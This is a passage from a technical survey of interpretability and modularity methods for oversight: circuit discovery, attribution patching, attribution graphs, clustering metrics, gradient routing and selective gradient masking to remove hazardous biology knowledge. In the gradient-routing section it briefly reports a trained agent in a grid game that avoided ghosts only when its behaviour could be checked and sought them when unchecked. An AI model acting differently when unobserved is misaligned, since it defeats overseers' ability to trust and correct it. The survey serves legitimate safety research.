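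The researchers compared this hand edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With only 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did but disturbed unrelated text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less, even though the researchers had picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents. Someone who edits by hand can state exactly what changed and why, but so far an overseer with enough examples would get fewer side effects from ordinary training.

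### Grouping subcomponents by description length

A subcomponent lies within one matrix, while a mechanism may run through several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues group subcomponents into larger components by the minimum description length principle, which prefers the shortest full description of the data. The cost of a grouping is

s₁(log₂ k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂ k + αr₂) + …

where k is the number of groups, s is the number of positions at which the network needs any member of a group, and r is the number of subcomponents in the group. It takes log₂ k bits to name one group out of k. The analyst chooses α, the price of describing each subcomponent.

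Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits. Two subcomponents, each in its own group, are each needed at 100 positions, 80 of which they share. Keeping them apart takes 200 × (10 + α) bits. The merged group would be needed at 120 positions and take 120 × (10 + 2α) bits, ignoring the tiny change in k. Merging therefore takes fewer bits when α is below 20. If they shared only 50 positions, merging would take fewer bits only when α is below 5. With α at 10, the pair sharing 80 positions would be merged and the pair sharing 50 would stay apart.

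The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, with some randomness so that it does not get stuck on a poor early choice. The researchers use the grouping reached when further merging no longer shortens the description. One resulting component combines a subcomponent from one attention layer with two from the next, and all three respond to opening angle brackets.

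The procedure assumes that parts needed together belong together, and that a shorter description is easier to understand. The first assumption fails when two separate mechanisms always operate at the same time, because they will look like one. The algorithm can also miss a single mechanism whose parts work at different positions in the text, as in an induction head, because it treats parts as needed together only if they are needed at the same position. The boundaries also depend on α, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. They rarely used the groups in their analysis because the individual subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret.

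### Weights that connect parts without a purpose

A strong connection between two parts of a model may do nothing useful, even when the list of parts is good. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic's Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examine a one-layer transformer that can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The correct token after "IN" is "E", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse.

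Connections like this arise because thousands of tokens and features share a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so strengthening one useful connection also alters others that use overlapping directions. Training does little to correct a bad connection if other parts of the network usually outweigh its effect. The researchers call these bad connections interference weights.

Turner and colleagues calculated all the direct connections between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, and scored each one by how much it changes the predictions. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The score identified useful connections much better than their raw strength did. But the model's 2.9 million weights expanded into 331 million connections, so the remaining 15% is still about 50 million. They conclude that discarding interference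 will not by itself make the model readable, and that researchers also need a better set of parts.

They expect similar interference between the parts that parameter decomposition finds. Causal importance offers some protection, since it depends on how the output changes when someone removes a part. But it does not show which connections between two important parts matter, so an analyst still has to test those on real text.

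Activations can also help researchers choose how to divide the weights. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, pair each piece of a weight matrix with one learned feature, so that the two switch on and off together, and train the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output. They tested this on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, which has over a hundred times as many parameters as Bushnaq and colleagues' model. In Gemma-2-2B, they gave a language model judge four texts that activated a piece and one that belonged to another piece. The judge identified the odd one 62% of the time, compared with 20%, or chance level, for pieces from the adversarial method.

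This raises serious concerns about how well the adversarial method works on larger models, although a piece can respond to a recognisable kind of text without being a real step in the computation. Cao and colleagues also left out both the requirement that the pieces add up to the original weights and the tests that remove unneeded pieces in different combinations, because these had mixed or negative effects in their trials. Without those tests, the training does not rule out a cancelling pair like A and B.

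## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, an analyst who has a list of its neurons, features or pieces of the weights still has to find out which of them contributed to the answer and how they affected one another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the steps that earlier researchers had followed by hand to find these sets of interacting parts, called circuits.

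The researcher starts with a behaviour that the model shows reliably and writes prompts that produce it. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. They also write a second set of similar prompts that lack whatever triggers the behaviour. In the war example, these prompts use a first year ending in 01, so almost any two-digit ending gives a later year. They then use a metric to reduce the model's output to one number, such as the total probability of endings above 17 minus the total probability of the rest.

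Next, the researcher treats the network as a graph. Its nodes might be attention heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons, and each edge carries one node's output to another. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an edge's value with its value from the altered prompt and measures how much the metric changes. The researcher discards the edges that make little difference, keeps the rest as the circuit, and works out what each part does.

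### Indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit, which performs the name task. The paper examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Its altered prompts replace the names with three different ones, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so there is no single right answer.

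The metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is a token's score before conversion to a probability. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They took a head's output from the altered prompt and fed it only to chosen later components, which separated the head's direct influence on them from its influence through other heads. Three heads near the end of the network directly raised the score of the right name. They attended mainly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy almost any name they attend to. The researchers then looked for the heads that steered this attention, and for the heads that those relied on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven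 classes.

| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Previous token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | Use that record to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
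| Name mover heads | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name if the name movers stop working |

Together, the heads discard the repeated name and output the other, which is the procedure described earlier for the Pythia models. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. A monitor that looked only for the name "John" in their output would miss much of the information they pass on.

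When Wang and colleagues set every head outside the circuit to its average on the altered prompts, 87% of the logit difference remained. The circuit failed the hardest of their other tests, which checked whether it left anything out. It also includes only attention heads. The researchers left the MLP blocks running, and the model could not do the task when they disabled every MLP block after the first.

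### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, testing each edge that enters a node. To test an edge, it substitutes the value from the altered prompt, and it removes the edge for good if

D(after removal) − D(before removal) < τ

where D is the KL divergence of the remaining circuit's predictions from the full model's, and τ is a threshold that the analyst chooses. On the task about the years of a war, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had identified all 68.

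ACDC was less dependable elsewhere. On two tiny networks built to carry out known algorithms, it did poorly when it replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it set activations to zero. In one case, the order in which it tested edges changed the result. Redundancy can make the order matter. In the earlier network whose output is the larger of A and B, ACDC would remove whichever it tested first and keep only half of the mechanism.

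### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the example of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If a is a component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on the altered prompt, and M is the metric, then

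effect = M(a) − M(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∂M/∂a

The gradient ∂M/∂a measures how fast the metric changes as the activation moves away from its original value. Two ordinary runs give the activations, and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust weights) gives all the gradients. The estimate is exact if the metric keeps changing at the same rate all the way from a to a′.

Suppose the metric depends on three components:

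M = 3a + b² + 5s(c), where s(c) = 1/(1 + e^(−c))

Like an attention weight, s(c) stays between 0 and 1 and is almost flat near both ends. The last two columns of the table add a correction for curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes.

| Component | Original and altered values | True effect | First-order estimate | With one correction | Corrected in four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
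| a | 1, 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| b | 2, 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| c | 6, −2 | 4.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.7 |

An analyst who kept the two highest first-order estimates would discard c, which has the largest effect. The curve is almost flat at c = 6, so the gradient there does not reflect the steep part further along.

Kramár and colleagues find the same failure in real attention heads that give nearly all their attention to one position. They fix it by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. The estimate can also fail when effects cancel. If a component adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1, but an estimate that puts the indirect part at −10 would make the component look irrelevant. To catch such cases, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through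 that layer. They also advise checking the top-scoring components with real activation patching. This removes false positives but cannot recover components that scored too low to be checked, so they patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much the search has missed.

The choice of metric can also make the method useless. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that the KL divergence between a model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero and so is every estimate. With other metrics, they scored all the edges and kept those with the highest scores. On one task, the scores matched real patching poorly (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect match), yet across three tasks the method recovered hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC did. Apparently, rough estimates can still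 rank most edges usefully. The comparison treats the hand-found circuits as correct, though Syed and colleagues concede that they are imperfect.

Zhang and Wang (2026) introduced the curvature correction in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They traced most of the error to the network's later layers rather than to the component under test. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. One correction moved it to 12th. In Llama 3.1 8B, correcting in five steps reduced the error for the five most important components from 20% to 3.5% on the name task, but only from 53% to 49% on factual recall. The benefit therefore depends heavily on the behaviour, and anyone tracing factual recall still needs to patch the main components directly.

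### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Attention heads and MLP blocks are large components that perform many unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a way to trace a single answer through learned features instead. The first step is to build a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

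In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attended to each position) and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but because the researchers have added back what the transcoder missed, the match is no evidence that the features explain the answer.

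With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum. An edge from source s to target t has the value

A(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)

where w is the total strength of the direct routes between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from "Dallas" features, 1 from "state" features and 2 from error nodes. The edges account for its whole input of 6, but a third of that input has no explanation, because nothing in the graph leads into an error node.

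Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues scale the edges into each node so that their sizes sum to 1 and collect them in a matrix A. The sum A + A² + A³ + … measures each node's influence along paths of every length. Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the answer typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.

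The researchers then group related features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped the three features into one supernode because only the word's first letter mattered for the answer. The grouping depends on the prompt and the analyst's judgement, and none of the automatic methods the researchers tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

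### From a prompt to an intervention

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for this answer contains parallel paths. One uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Others estimate the sum, and one feature on these paths represents a total of about 92. Together, the paths favour 95.

The path for the final digit needs an intermediate "lookup" feature that responds to the pair 6 and 9, because no feature can detect a general sum directly from the two numbers. A feature's input adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, so a feature that responded to both 1+4 and 2+3 would also have to respond to 1+3 or 2+4.

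To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6. Activity on the final-digit path fell, the estimate of size was mostly unaffected, and the model answered 98. The last digit changed while the tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicts, which is good evidence for separate paths. The experiment does not show how the model arrives at each wrong digit. The 8 matches the last digit of 9+9, but suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6+6 would suggest.

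*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same model, applied the method to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

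### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and even in those cases the graphs explain only a small fraction of the computation.

Frozen attention causes some of the failures. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but does not show why the model attended to it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph also does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

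Error nodes can completely hide where a decision came from. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also show only active features. A model may invent an answer because a "can't answer" feature stayed inactive, and an analyst has to suspect this to know to add that feature to the graph.

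The replacement model can also produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it leaves out a series of steps in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy network whose true circuit is known. In that network, a cross-layer transcoder could replace a circuit of several steps with a collection of single-step circuits that had the same outputs, and the usual penalty on active features can encourage this.

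Across many features, the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but much worse many layers later. An overseer can therefore use a graph to decide what to test, but should not treat a long chain in the graph as established until experiments on the original model support it.

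### Newer versions of the method

Researchers have since addressed some of these gaps. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs. Neuronpedia, an online platform for examining features, reports that several groups have built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings, including on openly available models.

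Work in 2026 has extended the graphs to new uses. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a base model with a version trained to reason, and shows only the computation that differs between them. This could help an auditor see what a round of training changed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that also take images, though human experts still pick out the final circuit.

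That manual work can take one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping, which cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a denser one. For 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one, it found a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

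An automated judge found the machine's groups at least as easy to interpret as human-made ones. One of the two tests may favour the machine, because it scores groups using the same kind of written descriptions that the machine used to form them. On the other test, which uses passages of text, the machine's groups and the human-made ones scored about the same. The method ignores where features are in the network and how they are connected, and on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure.

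When labelling takes little work, researchers can also search for unexpected mechanisms. Patel and colleagues labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, and a second model chose ten for human review. Two of the ten seemed interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The model may have been planning to name a river, but the researchers did not test this by intervening.

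### What a circuit tells an overseer

A circuit gives an overseer an account of one behaviour. It can show an incident investigator which parts of a prompt led to a harmful answer and which components to change to test that explanation. It can also suggest where the model will fail. GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding the repeated one, so Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" to make both names occur twice. The model then ranked the wrong name, "John", above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding an extra mention of John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the increase.

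However, the circuit did not fully explain the new errors. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which was absent from the original sentences. Wang and colleagues had mapped the circuit on one type of sentence, and adding a single sentence produced behaviour that their analysis did not cover.

A circuit therefore isn't enough to predict with certainty how the model will behave on other inputs. Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, and warn that a safety audit using the current method could easily miss the computation that matters. A company could trace a model's refusals of a thousand plainly worded malware requests and still be unable to explain its response to the scrambled one.

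## Dividing a whole network into modules, or training it to have them

A circuit covers one behaviour, so an overseer who wanted to certify a whole model would need many circuits and an account of how they fit together. Dividing the network into a few modules would make this easier, if an analyst could say what each module does. Someone checking a model for knowledge of toxins could then concentrate on the chemistry module.

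A module can be structural (strongly connected inside, weakly to the rest) or functional (doing one job). The two usually coincide in a car, where the brakes are a separate assembly and only brake, but they need not coincide in a trained network. Well-separated groups of neurons could each contribute to many jobs, or one job could be spread across all the groups. Structure is easier to measure because it is visible in the weights alone, so several researchers first looked for structural modules and then checked whether each did one job.

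### Scoring a division of the network

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph whose nodes are neurons. The strength of each connection is the size of its weight, ignoring the sign. They score a division into groups X₁ to X_k by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)

W(X) is the total strength of the connections that leave group X, and vol(X) is each neuron's total connection strength, summed over the neurons in X. A low score means that little of each group's connection strength leads outside it.

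Suppose neurons A and C are in one layer and B and D are in the next. The connections A–B and C–D have weight 1, while A–D and C–B have weight 0.1. The connection weights at each neuron add up to 1.1, so any pair of neurons has a volume of 2.2.

| Division | Calculation | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 0.2/2.2 + 0.2/2.2 | 0.18 |
| A with D, B with C | 2/2.2 + 2/2.2 | 1.82 |
| By layer: A with C, B with D | 2.2/2.2 + 2.2/2.2 | 2 |

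Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside the group. That share is 9% for the natural split and 91% for the opposite one. Layers make the worst possible modules by this measure, because neurons in the same layer are not directly connected.

A large network has far too many possible divisions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one by way of the matrix

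L = I − D⁻¹A

where I is the identity matrix, A lists the connection strengths and D lists each neuron's total. The algorithm computes the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, so every neuron ends up with k coordinates, and a standard clustering method groups neurons whose coordinates are similar. In the example, the first eigenvector gives all four neurons the same number and separates nothing. The second gives 1 to A and B and −1 to C and D, which is the natural split, and its eigenvalue is 0.18.

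### Comparison with shuffled networks

A network can get a low n-cut just by having a few large weights and many near zero. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer and check whether the trained network scores lower than its shuffled copies.

An earlier version of this work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), trained small networks on three image datasets, pruned 90% of their weights and divided each network into four groups. It trained half of the networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step. The table shows how many networks in each set of ten scored lower than all 320 of their shuffled copies.

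| Images | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 7 | 10 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10 | 10 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1 | 9 |

Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. The networks with and without dropout both classified about 42% of test images correctly, so poor performance does not explain this result. The 2021 paper also tested a larger, much more accurate type of network on CIFAR-10. It was typically no more clusterable than its shuffled copies unless training combined dropout with pruning. But six well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, were more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled copies.

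Even the successful networks were far from modular in absolute terms. The digit networks had an average n-cut of 2.00 without dropout and 1.84 with it, so about half of a typical group's connection strength led outside the group.

A low n-cut also does not show that the groups do anything meaningful. In one experiment, ten networks memorised random labels for 3,000 images of random noise. All ten were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, although the task has no sensible subtasks. But networks that had to add two different digits shown side by side were more clusterable, relative to shuffled copies, than networks shown the same digit in both halves of the image. A task with separable parts can therefore encourage clusters, but it is not their only cause.

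### Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared clusters of neurons in image networks with random groups of the same size from the same layer. They disabled each group and measured how much accuracy fell. They also searched for an image that would activate the whole group at once, because they expected neurons with related functions to respond to a common pattern.

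Unusually many clusters were very important to the network's accuracy, although in several networks the typical cluster mattered less than a random group. In most of the networks, a single image could activate a cluster more strongly than a random group. But the clusters did not specialise in particular classes of object. Disabling a cluster tended to reduce accuracy more evenly across classes than disabling random neurons did. The method is useful for deciding which groups to examine first, but it does not identify what any group does.

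Other researchers start from the function and search for the weights that perform it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, freeze a trained network and learn a mask that keeps or removes each weight. Training the mask rewards good performance on one subtask and penalises every weight kept. The mask can't rescale a weight, since that might create a function the network never had. They mask weights instead of neurons because two functions can share a neuron but use different weights.

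Csordás and colleagues trained one network to add or multiply two-digit numbers, depending on an extra input. The two operations used largely separate weights in the middle layers and shared more at the input and output, so there was some specialisation. Another network had to compute a + b and c + d through separate inputs and outputs. It learned two adders, although one would have been enough for both sums. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, accuracy on it fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, the figures were 2% and 100%.

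An editor who deleted one such module would leave the other running, much as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

In image classifiers, Csordás and colleagues also found sets of weights that a single class depended on. A class can apparently have its own weights without having its own cluster, though Hod and colleagues clustered different networks.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, controlled the structure directly by building a network from two densely connected groups of 100 neurons each. They varied p, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the groups that were present. Each group received one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even or mixed. Each group could therefore specialise in its own digit and send the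 other group only that digit's parity.

They measured specialisation in three ways: how well each digit could be identified from a group's output, where the weights selected by a learned mask for each digit were, and how much a group's activity depended on each digit. On the first and third measures, specialisation began to appear only when p fell below 0.01, or fewer than 100 connections each way. The mask measure began to rise at higher values of p but stayed fairly low until p was below about 0.11.

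At p = 0.01, about 1% of connections cross between the groups, whereas nearly half of the connection strength crossed in the pruned digit networks. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a count of connections and the other a sum of their strengths, but the gap is so large that finding clusters in an ordinary network gives little reason to expect those clusters to have separate functions.

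*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) supports the same conclusion in a larger model. Zhang pruned 70% of the weights from DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies images. The network's advantage over shuffled copies doubled, from 0.27 to 0.54 on a score based on the n-cut. Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduced the model's decisions about one class, such as alligators. In the original model, this set averaged 15% of about 74,000 nodes. In the pruned models, it was slightly larger, and the circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much. The circuits contained fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

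### Language models and mixtures of experts

Mixture-of-experts language models are already divided into modules, called experts, and a router chooses which experts process each token. The router switches each expert on or off as a unit, so an analyst does not need a clustering algorithm to find the boundaries between them. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes such designs with two functions, one that chooses which modules run and one that combines their outputs.

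It is less clear that each expert has a distinct function. inneratom-ai's check on two of these models suggests that experts receive different kinds of text, but an expert that receives most of the chemistry text may not be the only part of the model that stores knowledge of chemistry.

Even assigning a subject to an expert does not guarantee that the knowledge stays in that expert. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on children's stories, with one expert in each layer for stories that mentioned forests or trees and another for the rest. They then deleted the forest experts. When every forest story had been labelled, the deletion made the model worse at predicting forest stories. When some labels were missing, it made the model better at predicting them. The other experts had learned from far more text, including the unlabelled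 forest stories, and predicted forest stories better than the forest experts did.

There is less evidence on structure within ordinary language models. Zhang cites work that found that pruned subnetworks of BERT, an early language model, shared a core of attention heads. Researchers using parameter decomposition have also found attention behaviours that span most of the heads in a layer. Both results make it unlikely that a list of heads would serve as a list of functional modules.

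### Looking for the interfaces

An overseer might learn more by studying what modules send to one another than by explaining each module. Suppose a customer orders statues from a sculptor. If there are only ten designs, they can agree on a number for each. If there are millions, the customer has to describe the statue in parts, such as the number of figures and the expression on each face. Each part of the order must mean the same thing every time, or the sculptor will make the wrong statue. By the same reasoning, two modules that regularly work together in a network should develop a consistent format for their messages.

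Decoding that format could save a lot of work, because an analyst who understood it could read every message written in it. For the same reason, a programmer faced with a thousand programs in an unknown language would do well to learn the language first. Editing might also become safer, because changing a channel that exists to carry messages should have fewer side effects than changing a neuron in the middle of a computation. The most valuable format to decode would be the one the model uses for its knowledge of the world, if that knowledge has a uniform format.

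The argument assumes that networks have distinct modules, but large working software often lacks them. MySQL, a widely used database program, has a function called row_search_mvcc that runs during almost every query. It is more than 1,500 lines long and refers to hundreds of variables. Twenty years of optimisation have made it fast and presumably correct, but each improvement used whatever variable was convenient. Training likewise favours connecting a neuron to any other that carries useful information, even if the connection crosses a module boundary.

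This is a good reason not to expect tidy modules at every scale. It is weaker evidence against interfaces in general, because the rest of MySQL still calls that function through a fixed list of arguments, however tangled the code inside it is. The residual stream is also an obvious candidate for a common format in a transformer. Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers fits this idea. But every block reads from and writes to the stream, so knowing its format would not show where one module ends and another begins.

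### Rewarding a network for having clusters

If ordinary training does not produce useful modules, developers can change the training. Filan and colleagues added a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of L. Small eigenvalues, such as the 0.18 in the four-neuron example, mean that a network divides easily into groups.

They tested the penalty on small networks that classified shrunken images of digits, using 12 groups. In pruned networks, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies, up from four. Accuracy on new images dropped from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the trained networks had a higher average n-cut than their shuffled copies (8.93 against 8.14). The penalty mostly changed the sizes of the weights, not their arrangement.

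Another method, which takes less compute, gives each hidden neuron one of ten random tags before training, then strengthens connections between neurons with the same tag and weakens the others. This made simple networks more clusterable without losing accuracy, but had much less effect on convolutional networks, the usual type for images at the time.

Neither method specifies what a module should do. The penalty produces the intended structure but does not reliably make the modules specialise in function. Zhang cites a study of convolutional networks trained to be clusterable, in which the circuits for individual classes became smaller but the clusters became no more specialised.

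### Gradient routing

Developers who already know which ability they want to isolate can assign it to a place in the network. Training normally lets every example adjust every weight. Gradient routing, the method that Cloud and colleagues introduced, lets the developer decide which parts of the network each example may change. If L is the loss and v is a value computed inside the network, the method replaces the usual gradient with

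g(v) = Σ α · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over the values u that depend directly on v. Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 blocks learning along that connection for that example. The network still runs normally, so only the learning changes.

In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed learning about the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the words most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Sacramento", "Oregon" and "Texas", although they had routed only "California". They call this effect absorption. Once a region has learned part of a topic, it also reduces errors on related examples, so the rest of the network is under less pressure to learn the topic. Mixture-of-experts layers with one expert per subject do not get this benefit, because the assigned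 expert does not run on unlabelled text.

Absorption matters when labels are incomplete. In the experiment with forest stories, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons, routed selected words from labelled forest stories to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When some forest stories were unlabelled, this reduced the model's ability to predict forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when they routed more text.

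Results were more mixed in a model with 700 million parameters, where Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about viruses and genetics to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so they were not purely a biology module, and the model also relied on them heavily for general text. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two examples of the biology text, the loss stayed 0.18 above its original level on biology and only 0.03 above it on web text, so the model had lost some knowledge of biology that the retraining did not restore.

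Gradient routing can also separate goals. In a grid game with two kinds of target, Cloud and colleagues wanted a program that went to diamonds and avoided ghosts, but they could check which target it had reached in only some of the games. Ordinary training produced a program that avoided ghosts when a check was possible and went to them when it was not. Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to train one expert for each target, and then used only the diamond expert. With checks on 5% of targets, this approach did about as well as the other methods with six times as many. The game is very simple, and the approach works only if the program still behaves sensibly with one expert switched off.

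### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the target subject and treat the training text in three ways.

| Training text | How the model runs | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Normally | Only the reserved ones |
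| Labelled as other subjects | With the reserved parts off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | Normally | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The model has already run on other subjects with the reserved parts off, so removing them should not cause the kind of general damage seen in the virus experiment.

To measure how much knowledge ended up outside the reserved parts, they trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, reserved parts of it for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they removed those parts, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 words or word fragments, less than 1% of the 144 million unlabelled ones it had seen. This share fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though even the largest was tiny by current standards.

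A harder test targeted biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The reserved parts were one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. At any level of general performance, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, probably because other articles also contain some biology. The method slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5% or 6% of the computing budget.

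Relearning gives the best evidence about whether the reserved parts held the knowledge. If other parts of the network had kept a copy, a little further training on biology should restore it. Shilov and colleagues counted the training steps needed to match the performance of a model from which nothing had been removed.

| Method | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| Disrupting a trained model's internal states on biology text (RMU) | 50 |
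| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

A model that is worse in general might also relearn more slowly. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, the small advantage over leaving out biology articles disappeared in the later stages of retraining. The knowledge was still about as hard to recover as if the model had never read those articles, which is a much stronger result than any the clustering methods achieved.

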